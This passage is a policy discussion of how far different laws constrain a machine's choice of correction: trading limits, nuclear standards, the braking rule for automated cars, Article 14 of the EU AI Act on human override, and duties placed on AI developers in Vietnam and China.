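These rules set when a machine must stop, when it must act and how far it may go, but they leave its choice of correction much less restricted. The trading rule only rejects orders, so a foolish order within the limits goes through. The nuclear standards determine whether an operator or a machine should act, but engineers choose the machine's response years in advance, and a regulator can review it before the plant starts.

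The rule for automated cars comes closest to governing a correction. During the stop, the car must aim to slow down no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in about four seconds and 35 metres. The car originally had to stay in its lane, but later amendments allow lane changes. The regulation can be specific enough to leave the car little choice because a car on a motorway has few options to begin with.

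Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems with far more choice in how they respond, and gives the least guidance on how they should use it. It requires that an overseer be able to override the output but has no test for whether one correction is better than another. Perez adds that the Act doesn't define a safe state. Some other AI laws mention corrections, but as duties of the companies. Vietnam's law requires developers to "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall" a system after a serious incident, and China's rules require providers to retrain a model that produces illegal content.

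General law closes part of this gap. If the law requires a clinic to keep its access logs, the clinic can't avoid that duty by letting software delete them to free space on a full disk. Such laws can forbid a correction however the software ranks the outcomes. But they allow the software either to close the booking page or to slow the whole service down, and patients have as much reason to care about which it does.
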